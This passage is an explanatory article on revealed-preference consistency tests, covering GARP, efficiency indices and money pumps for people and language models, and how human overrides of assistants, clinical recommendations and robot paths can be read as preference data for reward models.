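Long records have the opposite problem, because almost everyone fails. Suppose a person has a stable ranking but picks the lower-ranked option from a pair 10 per cent of the time. Among any three options, a cycle appears if the person gets only the top-versus-bottom comparison wrong, or only the other two wrong, which has a 9 per cent chance of happening. Twenty chatbot answers contain 1,140 sets of three, so a person who compared every pair would produce about 100 cycles on average. Someone choosing at random would produce about 285. An exact test rejects both records, so we need to look at how far each one departs from consistency.

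For purchases, the usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which allows the buyer to waste some money. At level *e*, buying *x* reveals a preference for *x* over *y* only if *y* would have cost no more than *e* times what the buyer spent. Lowering *e* from 1 discards comparisons, starting with those where the other bundle cost almost as much. The index is the largest value that *e* can reach or approach while the record still satisfies GARP. In each of the traveller's two purchases, the other bundle would have cost £4 instead of £5, so the contradiction disappears when *e* falls to 4/5 and the index is 0.8. The traveller's choices therefore fit a fixed utility function if we allow up to 20 per cent of the budget to be wasted.

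Echenique, Lee and Shum instead measure how much money a trader could extract from the buyer. A trader could buy the traveller's first bundle at the second week's prices for £4 and sell it to the traveller at the first week's prices for £5. The trader could do the same with the second bundle, buying at the first week's prices and selling at the second week's. The total profit would be £2 on the traveller's £10 of spending. Economists call a person who can be exploited in this way a money pump.

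Houtman and Maks count the choices in the largest set that satisfies the axiom. For the traveller, this is one purchase out of two. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, compute all these measures except the money pump for a large panel. Their appendix lists two drawbacks of counting: it may discard a choice that a tiny change in the budget would have reconciled with the others, and it takes a lot of computation. But counting needs no prices, so unlike the other two measures it also works for choices between train journeys or chatbot answers. In Record C, the largest consistent set is two choices out of three.

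The measures can disagree. Suppose that in one week wi-fi and the lounge both cost £1 an hour, and the traveller buys two hours of wi-fi and one of lounge time for £3. The reverse bundle would also have cost £3. The next week, lounge time goes up to £2 an hour and the traveller buys the reverse bundle for £5, although the first bundle would have cost £4. These choices violate GARP, but the efficiency index is still 1, because the first comparison is an exact tie in cost and drops out as soon as *e* is even slightly below 1. Andrews points out this flaw and proves that it occurs with probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range. Money-pump measures detect every violation, but he notes that they can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

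| Record | Efficiency index | Largest consistent set | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped prices | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | £2 of £10 |
| Three goods in a cycle | 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 12 |
| Exact tie, then a cheaper bundle | 1 | 1 of 2 | £1 of £8 |

One bad choice can also greatly lower the efficiency index, while many small violations may leave it high. Varian's refinement lets the allowance for waste differ between purchases. The refinement may matter little in practice for comparing people, because Polisson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between Afriat's index and Varian's in one experiment with 207 participants.

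### How consistent are people?

Choi and colleagues ran their experiment online with 1,182 adults from the CentERpanel, a survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the participant saw a line on a graph and picked a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer then chose one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line, which varied at random between rounds, determined how many red points the participant gave up for each extra blue one. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant a euro for every four points earned in it.

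The average efficiency index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers, who all violated GARP and had an average index of 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones, so most people were not choosing at random. But only 269 participants, or 23 per cent, had no violations, and Polisson and colleagues counted only 231 in the same data. Varian had suggested treating anyone above 0.95 as close enough to consistent, and 45 per cent of the panel met that standard. There is no theoretical reason for choosing 0.95 over some other number.

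Younger participants, and those with more education or higher incomes, tended to be more consistent. A score one standard deviation higher on the index went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Choi and colleagues take this to mean that the index measures a general ability to make decisions. The link is a correlation, but the index probably measures more than slips of the mouse.

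Dembo and colleagues gave 168 students at two Californian universities a harder version of the test, with three accounts instead of two and 50 rounds instead of 25. Only 16 per cent were perfectly consistent, yet 63 per cent scored above 0.95 and the median was 0.968. Adding choices to a record can only lower its score or leave it unchanged, so a perfect score is harder to get on a longer test. The fall in perfect scores therefore doesn't show that the students were less consistent than the Dutch panel.

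With a third account, Dembo and colleagues could also check whether people's inconsistencies are direct contradictions or only longer cycles, which is impossible with two. All 141 students who violated GARP also violated the weak axiom, so none had only longer cycles. For all but four students, the index value that removed the direct contradictions also removed every cycle. A theory in which people have definite but circular preferences would not explain these data, since it rules out direct contradictions too. Comparisons of AI outputs still need a cycle search, because an annotator may see each pair only once and so have no chance to contradict an earlier choice directly.

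### What a consistent person may still get wrong

In the Dutch experiment, someone who moved the pointer to the blue end of every line would get a perfect consistency score. These choices maximise the number of blue points, which is a stable objective, but they make little sense when the red account is just as likely to pay out and its points are cheaper. Choi and colleagues note that people may adopt simple rules to cope with a complicated problem, in which case the ordering their choices reveal may not be their true one.

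A stricter test can catch some of these cases. Suppose a blue point costs 1 and a red point costs 2, and a participant buys one blue and two red for 5. Two blue and one red would have given the same chances of the same prizes for 4. This single choice doesn't violate GARP, because a utility function that puts extra value on red points explains it. Dembo and colleagues therefore also require the utility function to depend only on the prizes and their probabilities, and to increase when the prospects improve. No student passed this test perfectly, and the share scoring above 0.95 fell from 63 to 28 per cent. When Polisson and colleagues applied the same requirement to the Dutch data, the share fell from 45 to 23 per cent. So roughly half of those who looked nearly consistent were not close to maximising any utility function that meets this requirement.

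The researchers could add this requirement because they knew that the two colours were equally likely and that colour was irrelevant to the payment. Developers who collect choices between essays or travel plans usually have no such benchmark. More than one ordering can also fit choices that score perfectly. For example, the traveller's reversed purchases have an index of 1, but they left the ranking of the two bundles open.

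### What a failure may mean

Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons why people violate GARP. They may miscalculate, click in the wrong place, or use a rule of thumb that gives inconsistent results. The way the experimenter presents the options may also influence them. Or, as with the traveller's suitcase, their utility may depend on something the record leaves out, such as the date or the outcome they have come to expect.

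Contradictions in logs of choices between pairs can also come from indifference or from mistakes in the log. Someone who regards three answers as equally good, and has to pick one from each pair at random, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Letting annotators mark a tie removes this problem. As an example of a mistake in the log, if the direct train had sold out before the traveller opened the app, but the assistant recorded it as available, taking *b* would look like a rejection of *a*. The error in the developers' data would then explain the contradiction without any theory of the traveller's mind.

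A consistency score cannot separate these explanations, but further evidence sometimes can. Repeating a menu within a few minutes shows how often people make mistakes, because their tastes have had little time to change. Showing the same pair in both orders shows whether presentation affects the choice. If preferences drifted over time, the first and second halves of the record should each be much more consistent than the whole, and more consistent than halves drawn at random. The comparison with random halves is needed because half a record never scores worse than the whole.

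Dembo and colleagues drew random halves of each student's record and scored them on their stricter test. The average scores for the halves correlated at 0.97 with the scores for the full records. They conclude that occasional lapses into near-random choice are unlikely to explain the students' errors, because lapses would have made the two scores differ more.

### The same tests on language models

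In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, budget problems about risk, choices over time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that the average efficiency index exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods and there were fairly few budgets, so he suggests harder tests. A researcher can easily give a model thousands of synthetic problems, whereas people tire after a few dozen.

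Andrews also proposes penalizing a model during training by how far its index falls below 1. He would keep the model in one role throughout each batch of questions, because it is unclear why it should have the same utility function when playing a doctor as when playing a banker. Roles can affect the result even in a single task. In a study he cites by Wen (2025), giving the model a specialist persona, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

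In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model chose one of two tasks and then had to start doing it. One experiment used 200 questions in 20 sets of ten, and each model chose between every pair within each set. Random choices on a set of ten would almost always produce a cycle, so the test has plenty of power. The researchers measured consistency by the probability that three tasks taken at random would form a cycle.

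More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between the probability of a cycle and a general index of model capability. Part of this trend comes from models that favour the option in one position, either first or second. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias produces choices between tasks that look random and contain many cycles. If the researchers had always listed the tasks alphabetically, the same bias would have produced a perfectly consistent ranking of tasks by name.

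Without the six most strongly biased models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, on tasks from real occupations, the same exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, arguing that a model with circular choices is incoherent whatever the cause. But the cause matters to someone trying to recover a ranking, because showing each pair in both orders can cancel out a preference for the first position but cannot remove a real cycle. The study has no human participants, so it does not show whether models are more consistent than people on these tasks.

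It is unclear whether the method of preference training affects consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that no study had run GARP or strong-axiom checks on models trained with methods that relax the Bradley-Terry assumption. Some of these methods treat training as a game between two models and can accommodate circular preferences. The more recent experiment by Wang and colleagues tests deployed models for cycles but does not compare training methods. The researchers also had no access to the models' versions from before fine-tuning, so they could not measure what fine-tuning had changed. Rawat warns that results from such tests vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject, and recommends using them to diagnose a trained system, not as proof that it has a stable utility function.

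The choice of test matters for a reward model. A standard reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single number, so its rankings of answers to the same prompt can never contain a cycle. It would pass a test for cycles even if it had learned nothing from the annotators. Its scores can still conflict across prompts, because the prompt is part of its input. For example, given two prompts with the traveller's two sets of prices, it could score two hours of wi-fi and one of lounge time highest under the first, and one hour of wi-fi and two of lounge time highest under the second. A budget test would detect this conflict, which is the same as the earlier £5 contradiction.

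## What does a human override reveal, and can a record of overrides be tested?

Revealed-preference tests apply to choices from known menus. The travel assistant's log records only the itinerary the assistant proposed and how the traveller responded, so anyone who wants to test the log must first decide what else the traveller could have done.

### What menu does a correction imply?

A veto is a choice between the proposal and whatever happens without it. If the traveller cancels *c* and nothing takes its place, the traveller has chosen staying at home over *c*, which is no evidence about *a* or *b*. The other responses fit the same pattern:

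| Response | Menu | Ranking it implies if responding takes no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The proposal and the fallback | The fallback above the proposal |
| Replacement | The proposal and every substitute the person could see | The substitute above the proposal, and at least as good as the other substitutes |
| Edit | The proposal and every version the person could have made from it | The edited version above the proposal, and at least as good as the other versions |
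| Takeover | The system's next steps and the person's own | The person's own steps above those they expected from the system |
| Acceptance | The proposal and everything the person could have had instead | The proposal at least as good as the rest |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this translation a general form. They treat any human response to a robot as a choice from a set of options, which the robot may have to infer, and assume that the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

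probability of response *c* = exp(*β r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / the sum of exp(*β r*(*ψ*(*c′*))) over every response *c′* on the menu.

Here *r* is the reward function and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The reward function scores only the robot's movements, so the grounding function, *ψ*, turns each human response, such as pressing an off button, into something it can score. Jeon and colleagues let the button stand for the path the robot has followed so far, and then standing still until time runs out. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was going to take. Pressing the button is therefore evidence that stopping was better than carrying on, but not evidence about any third path. With only two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with every difference in reward multiplied by *β*.

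The same physical act can be interpreted as a choice from different sets of options. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from the edge of a table. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways in which earlier researchers interpreted such a push. In one, the person chose it from all the pushes they could have made, and the robot bends the rest of its path smoothly to fit, so the new path is the best that any push could have produced. In the other, the person chose only between the old path and the new one, so the new path is just the better of the two. A robot that uses the first interpretation will learn more from each push, but it will learn something false if the person just wanted the arm out of the way.

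The meaning of a response also depends on which other kinds of response were possible. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either switch a robot off or correct its path across a grid with patches of lava. When every possible correction led through the lava, the best response was to switch the robot off. A robot that considered the corrections the person had passed up became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off button. This inference works only if people weigh one kind of response against the other. When the simulated person picked between them at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice formed badly wrong beliefs about the reward.

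### What if the menu is wrong?

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot relying on an unobserved menu may get the menu wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when it does. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they have not noticed a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

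Some mistakes about the menu do far more harm than others. Suppose *a* and *b* have sold out, so the traveller chooses between *c* and *d*, and takes *c*. If the developers assume that all four itineraries were available, they will correctly infer that *c* is better than *d*, but wrongly infer that it is better than *a* and *b*. If they assume the menu was {*a, b, c*}, they will make only the wrong inferences. The traveller appears to prefer the worst of the three itineraries, so the reward model learns that changing trains is desirable.

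Freedman and colleagues simulated both kinds of mistake in four small grid worlds, using 24 pairs of real and assumed menus for each kind. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses compared with one that knows the real menu. When the assumed menu contained the whole real menu plus a better option, the mean regret was 0.23. When the menus overlapped only partly and the best option was only on the assumed menu, the mean was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chose what was the worst option on the assumed menu, as in the example of the sold-out trains, and the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

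When the best option was on both menus, the mistakes did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would respond the same way to either menu and each menu is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one, because each harmful mistake is then matched by an equally likely one that helps by the same amount. They suggest assuming a large menu when in doubt. But these averages come from randomly generated menus in toy problems, and a realistic bias can do more damage. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot's assumed menu differed from the real one by a single path, and the regret was 0.67. Developers of a travel assistant can avoid some of these mistakes by logging which itineraries were on the screen.

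The assistant can also misjudge which options fit the request. If a traveller asks for a morning train, it may propose the 12.15. If the traveller replaces this with the 10.30, the override may be evidence about what the traveller means by "morning", not about which train is better.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study what an observer can learn from the recommendations of a system that may misread menus. They assume that the system has one strict ranking but applies it to its own interpretation of the menu, which may leave out options or include ones that are not there. Their only restriction is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the system's interpretation of it. Suppose the system recommends *b* from {*b, c*} and *a* from {*a, b, c*}. It must have included *b* in its interpretation of the smaller menu, and therefore of the larger one, so it must rank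 *a* above *b*. But its recommendation of *a* is no evidence of how it ranks *c*, because it may have overlooked *c*.

Kops and Tsakas prove that some ranking and some interpretation of this kind explain the recommendations if and only if such inferences never form a cycle. The inferences often determine only part of the ranking, so all of a system's recommendations could suit a user even though its ranking differs from theirs.

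The weak axiom is a stricter condition. Kops and Tsakas show that a set of recommendations, one for every possible menu, satisfies it exactly when a system with a fixed ranking could have produced them by reading every menu correctly. The result assumes, as usual, that each recommendation is on the menu. Without that assumption, an assistant that answered *a* to every request would also satisfy the axiom. A violation may therefore come from a misread menu instead of an unstable ranking. A system can also misread menus and still pass. If it wrongly added the worst itinerary to every menu, its recommendations would not change.

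### How the effort of overriding distorts the record

Even with the right menu, a person may accept an option they don't prefer because overriding takes effort. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that people may weigh the robot's reward against their own effort, but their formula leaves effort out. The effort of overriding can make consistent preferences look circular. The example and test below were derived for this discussion and do not come from the literature.

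Suppose the traveller's utilities are 2.0 for *a*, 1.4 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*. Replacing a proposal costs 1 in the same units, because the traveller has to open the app and find the other train. The traveller therefore replaces a proposal only if the gain is more than 1. On three occasions the assistant proposes one itinerary and one alternative is available:

| Proposal | Alternative | Gain from replacing | Response | Ranking if we ignore the cost |
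|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | *a* | 0.6 | Accept | *b* above *a* |
| *c* | *b* | 0.6 | Accept | *c* above *b* |
| *c* | *a* | 1.2 | Replace | *a* above *c* |

The last column ranks *b* above *a*, *a* above *c*, and *c* above *b*. This cycle means the record violates the strong axiom, even though one fixed utility function produced every response.

To repair the reading, treat each response as evidence about the size of a difference in utility. Let *k* be the cost of an override, and assume it is the same every time. If the traveller accepts a proposal, no available alternative is better by more than *k*. If the traveller replaces it, the substitute is better by more than *k*. The three responses then mean that

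*u_a − u_b ≤ k*, *u_b − u_c ≤ k* and *u_a − u_c > k*.

The true utilities satisfy all three inequalities, as do many others, but all of them give the same ranking. Itinerary *a* is more than *k* above *c*, and *b* is at most *k* above *c*, so *a* must be above *b*. Since *a* is also at most *k* above *b*, *b* must be above *c*. The record that looked circular therefore establishes the full ranking *a, b, c*, even though the lower-ranked itinerary was accepted both times.

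### A consistency test that allows for the cost

A longer record can be drawn as a graph. Override arrows run from each substitute to the proposal it replaced, and acceptance arrows run from each accepted proposal to every alternative on its menu. An override arrow from *x* to *y* means that *u_x > u_y + k*, and an acceptance arrow means that *u_x ≥ u_y − k*.

Now add up these inequalities around a cycle. The utilities cancel, because the cycle ends where it began. Each override contributes *k* and each acceptance contributes −*k*, so a cycle with *m* overrides and *n* acceptances, where *m* is at least 1, implies that

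0 > (*m − n*)*k*.

This is impossible if *n* ≤ *m*, so a record fails if it contains a cycle with at least one override and no more acceptances than overrides.

If there is no such cycle, some utility function fits. Let *k* be 1 and let *N* be the number of options in the record. Each acceptance arrow has the value −1, and each override arrow has the value 1 + 1/*N*, slightly more than 1 because an override requires a gain strictly greater than the cost. Every cycle that visits no option twice has a negative total, since it contains either no overrides or at least one more acceptance than overrides. Going round a cycle therefore never increases a route's total. Let the utility of each option be the largest total of any route that starts there, counting a route with no arrows as zero. If an arrow leads from *x* to *y*, one route from *x* takes that arrow and then the best route from *y*. The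 utility of *x* is therefore at least the utility of *y* plus the value of the arrow, which is the condition the arrow represents.

A computer can do this search with the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding the best routes through a network. Choosing one substitute from several also shows that it is at least as good as the others. All the substitutes take the same effort, so these comparisons add arrows with a value of zero and do not change the rule.

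The traveller's three responses pass the test because their cycle has one override and two acceptances. They would fail if the traveller accepted *b* when *a* was available and on another day replaced *b* with *a*, because that cycle has one override and one acceptance. A record can also fail without a direct contradiction. Suppose the traveller replaces *c* with *b* and *b* with *a*, but accepts *c* when *a* is available. The two overrides imply that the traveller values *a* more than 2*k* above *c*, but the acceptance implies a difference of at most *k*.

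In Duncan Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the same inequalities arise instead because people cannot perfectly discriminate between utilities. Someone may be unable to tell *a* from *b*, or *b* from *c*, and still clearly prefer *a* to *c*, so Luce questioned the assumption that indifference is transitive. In his theory, a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Such a preference is called a semiorder. *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (Jamison and Lau, 1973) brought the idea into the economic theory of choice, which had usually assumed virtually perfect discrimination. The cost of overriding corresponds to Luce's threshold, so if someone faced every itinerary as a proposal against every other, their overrides would form a semiorder.

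According to *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017), the model goes back to Wiener in 1915, and Scott and Suppes characterised it in 1958. For a complete record, their result reduces the search for cycles to two conditions:

- If the traveller replaces *b* with *a* and *d* with *c*, they must also replace *d* with *a* or *b* with *c*.
- If the traveller replaces *b* with *a* and *c* with *b*, then for any other itinerary *d* they must replace *d* with *a* or *c* with *d*.

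Breaking either condition creates a cycle of two overrides and two acceptances. Real logs rarely cover every pair in both directions, so testing them still requires the full search.

The test also depends on the assumption that the cost is constant. Cancelling a non-refundable ticket may take more effort than cancelling a flexible one, and any override takes more effort when the traveller is in a hurry. Weaker assumptions about the cost leave fewer records that fail:

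| Cost of overriding | Cycles that no fixed utility can explain |
|---|---|
| Zero | At least one override |
| Positive and constant | At least one override, and no more acceptances than overrides |
| Positive and fixed for each proposal | At least one override, and never two acceptances in a row |
| Positive, and free to differ every time | Overrides only |

In the last row, any acceptance could be due to a high cost on that occasion, so the test can't use acceptances. Knowing roughly how much the cost varies would make some of them usable. For example, if the highest cost is twice the lowest, a cycle fails when it has at least one override and at least twice as many overrides as acceptances. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) studies a related generalisation of semiorders, with a hidden utility and two thresholds instead of one.

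### Acceptance without attention, and deference to the machine

If a traveller never opens the assistant's message, the proposal counts as accepted only because the assistant went ahead with it. Developers should leave such acceptances out of the record. If they can't identify these acceptances, the last row of the table applies, and only overrides count. Logging whether the traveller opened the message would help, though someone can open a message without reading it.

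Deference is harder to detect. The traveller may accept *c* because the assistant proposed it, assuming the assistant has information about a strike or a delay. Suppose this trust adds a fixed amount *t* to the appeal of anything the assistant proposes. The traveller then overrides only if the gain is more than *k + t*. This trust has the same effect on the record as an increase in *k*, the trouble of overriding, so no set of overrides and acceptances can separate the two.

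A person with stable preferences can fail the test if their trust in the assistant changes. For example, the traveller might replace *b* with *a* in May, come to rely on the assistant over the summer, and accept *b* in September with *a* still available. This counts as a contradiction under the constant-cost test. A researcher who checked the May and September records separately would find no conflict in either, but could not tell whether the traveller's trust or preferences had changed.

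### Why a record of overrides is easy to pass

Vetoes hardly test consistency when the fallback is always the same. Each decision compares a proposal only with the fallback, so a traveller can contradict themselves only by vetoing a proposal once and accepting it another time. A traveller who tossed a coin to decide on each of a thousand different itineraries would therefore pass. If the assistant proposed each of ten itineraries twice, a traveller tossing a coin each time would pass only about once in a thousand tries. Passing would still show only that the traveller sorts itineraries into acceptable and unacceptable, not that they rank the itineraries within each group.

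Replacements can provide a much stronger test if the assistant makes a wide enough range of proposals. Suppose it proposes each of three itineraries twice, each time with a different one of the other two as the only alternative. A traveller who tossed a coin for each of these six proposals would produce one of 64 equally likely records, of which 19, or about 30 per cent, pass the constant-cost test. With four itineraries there are 12 proposals and 4,096 possible records, of which 183, or about 4 per cent, pass. These counts are the numbers of semiorders on three and four labelled options.

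A working assistant would not make all these proposals, because its job is to propose the best itinerary it can find. When it succeeds, the traveller accepts, and a record with no overrides always passes the test. When it fails and the traveller replaces *b* with *a*, the assistant learns to stop proposing *b* when *a* is available, so the traveller has no opportunity to contradict that override. Testing an accurate assistant's log therefore has very little power to reveal inconsistency.

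Limiting the options a person sees can also hide their mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that narrows down the options before a person picks one. In one example, Alice has three possible routes and prefers the first, but 10 per cent of the time she wrongly ranks the second above it. If a map service shows her only the first and third routes, she always chooses correctly. Song and colleagues use the example to show how an algorithm can help someone whose preferences it does not share. But Alice's choices would look perfectly consistent to a researcher who had only the map service's log, because the log would never include the one comparison she sometimes gets wrong.

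### Overrides in medicine

Clinicians often override computer recommendations. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46 to 96 per cent across studies. Most researchers have treated these overrides as a sign that the alerts were failing. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, propose using them as preference data to train a reward model.

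Each record in the framework identifies the clinician and contains the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action the clinician took and the clinic's payment contract. The developers later add what happened to the patient. The clinician can accept, modify or reject the recommendation. A modification shows both that the clinician preferred something else and that the original was close to right. For a rejection, the developers have to link the refused recommendation to what the clinician did next, because otherwise they don't know what the clinician chose instead.

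Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types, and would use only one of them as direct evidence about the best treatment:

| Type | Example | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says they are not taking a medicine, but this is not in their notes | Add the missing information to the patient's description |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | Update the reward model |
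| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to explain the drug on this visit | Leave the override out |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the treatment | Add the rule to the description of the clinic |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug, and refers them elsewhere | Update a separate model of the clinician's skills |

They illustrate the problem with an example in which three clinicians receive the same recommendation, to start a heart-failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor. The first checks the patient's test results and accepts. The second knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started anyone on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts without assessing the recommendation, as she does with 95 per cent of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against,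 but only the first response is reliable evidence about the treatment.

For the second clinician, the problem is reversed. Accepting takes more effort than overriding, so an override no longer shows that the clinician thought the substitute was better for the patient. Singh and colleagues warn that if 35 of 50 clinicians overrode a correct recommendation to save effort, a simple reward model would learn to stop making it. They propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. They would estimate that skill from how well the reward model predicts each clinician's responses, so the skill estimates and the reward model would depend on each other. They recognise this circularity and suggest checking the result against patients' outcomes, but doctors treat sicker patients differently, which makes it difficult to work out which action caused an outcome.

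The five types also make a consistency test harder, because clinicians do not label their overrides and developers have to infer the type. A researcher who can attribute any contradictory override to a lack of time can remove every contradiction from the record. The classification therefore has to come before the test and rest on separate evidence, such as a reason the clinician selected when overriding.

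Singh and colleagues report no data that would test their framework. They say that validation is under way, and they describe their estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 interactions per clinician in six months as illustrative. They say no earlier work treats overrides of clinical decision support as preference data for training a reward model. The earlier studies they describe measure how often clinicians override, predict when they will, or review whether they were right to. These results don't show whether one clinician's overrides fit a single ranking.

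### Collecting a record that could fail

For a log to reveal inconsistency, developers have to include some proposals that test for it. They can repeat a proposal after a short interval, as with ordinary menus. They can also swap the proposal and the alternative to see how much the cost of overriding matters. If the traveller accepts *b* when *a* is the alternative, and *a* when *b* is, the constant-cost model implies that the two utilities differ by no more than *k*. A few randomly chosen proposals would cover pairs that the assistant would otherwise never offer.

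Such proposals would also help with a problem that Singh and colleagues describe. Once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the log cannot show that dropping it was a mistake. They suggest bringing back low-rated recommendations from time to time and checking them against separate validation cases. An occasional inferior proposal for a train journey delays the traveller by a few seconds, but a clinician who accepts nearly everything might act on an inferior recommendation.

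## How uniquely do corrections fix a reward?

A record of corrections that passes a consistency test fits at least one utility function, and usually many. This is easy to see in robots that learn from physical pushes, because their designers write the reward function as a short list of numbers. Each push rules out some lists, and when the lists have only two numbers, we can draw the ones that remain.

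### How a robot learns from a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table, and someone pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell from that height. Many robots give way to such a push and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong. Their robot revises the function during the task and carries the mug lower the rest of the way.

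The designers describe each path by a few features, which are measurable properties such as the mug's height or its distance from a laptop. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features:

*reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …*

The designers supply the features, and the robot has to learn the weights. After a push it takes three steps:

1. It estimates the path the person wanted by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push.
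2. It subtracts the features of the planned path from those of the corrected path.
3. It adds *α* times this difference to the weights, where *α* sets the size of the step, and plans a new path.

The third step comes from a model in which people are more likely to make a correction if it leads to a path with a high reward and takes little effort. After some approximations, the log-probability of a correction is the weighted sum of the feature differences minus a term for effort. The effort term does not contain the weights, so the robot can ignore it when looking for the best weights. The remaining sum has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the weights grow in the direction of the feature differences. Bajcsy and colleagues get a single answer by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights and the step size as well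 as on the corrections.

Ten people tested the method by teaching a robot to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing than with one that returned to its planned path, and the learning robot's paths were closer to the target. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well the robot understood the task at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, though they found its reactions no easier to anticipate. Bajcsy and colleagues had chosen the target paths themselves and shown them to the participants, and they scored only the feature that needed to change. The study therefore shows that people can steer such a robot to a known target, but not that the robot learned the right weights, because many different weights could lead to the same path.

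### What each push rules out

Take two features, how low the mug is (*f₁*) and how far it is from the laptop (*f₂*), and suppose the person makes two corrections. If each corrected path has a higher reward than the planned one, the weighted sum of its feature differences must be positive:

| Correction | Change in *f₁* | Change in *f₂* | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push down, which brings the mug nearer the laptop | 1 | −0.5 | *w₂* is less than 2*w₁* |
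| Push away from the laptop, which raises the mug a little | −0.2 | 1 | *w₂* is more than 0.2*w₁* |

On a graph of *w₂* against *w₁*, each correction rules out the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. Together, the two corrections leave a wedge in which *w₁* is positive and *w₂* is between 0.2 and 2 times *w₁*.

Different weights within the wedge can lead to different choices about new paths. Suppose two robots receive both corrections and update their weights with a step size of 0.5, one starting from (0.5, 0) and the other from (0, 0.5). The feature differences add up to (0.8, 0.5), so the first robot ends at (0.9, 0.25) and the second at (0.4, 0.75). Both final sets of weights fit both corrections. But if a new path would lower the mug by one unit and bring it one unit closer to the laptop, the first robot would take it and the second would not.

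Such inequalities cannot fix the scale of the weights, however many there are. If (1, 1) satisfies them, so does (10, 10). Allowing for human error does not fix the scale either, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Doubling all the weights while halving *β*, the reliability parameter in Jeon and colleagues' formula, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weights whose squares add up to one.

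The effort of pushing could serve as a unit, like the cost of an override. Pushes would then put a lower bound on the size of the weights, but an upper bound would require occasions when the person saw a possible improvement and chose not to push.

Corrections also do not constrain the weight of a feature they never change, such as the mug's tilt. The same is true of some combinations of features. If every push that lowers the mug also moves it an equal distance away from the laptop, we can infer only that *w₁* + *w₂* is positive. Weights of (1, 1) and (6, −4) both fit, although the second pair rewards the robot for approaching the laptop. More pushes of the same kind would not rule out either pair.

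The algorithm in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) keeps the set of all weights that are still possible, and each correction cuts part of it away. The size of the cut depends on the correction's direction and on the weights the robot was using at the time, so the paper proposes a way of choosing those weights that guarantees convergence. The inequalities that define the cuts include a constant, so the cuts need not pass through the origin and can also limit the scale of the weights. Such a constant appears, for example, if designers fix one weight in advance and use it as the unit for the others.

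All of this assumes that people meant every change their push produced. Someone pushing an arm with several joints can easily tilt the mug while trying to lower it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call it unintended learning when the robot learns from such accidents. They therefore update only the weight of the feature most correlated with the correction. In the example, the push down would then show only that *w₁* is positive, and the push away from the laptop only that *w₂* is. The wedge would widen to include every pair of positive weights. This interpretation is safer if the mug moved towards the laptop by accident, but it discards information if the person accepted that movement in order to lower the mug.

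### When the person's reason is not among the features

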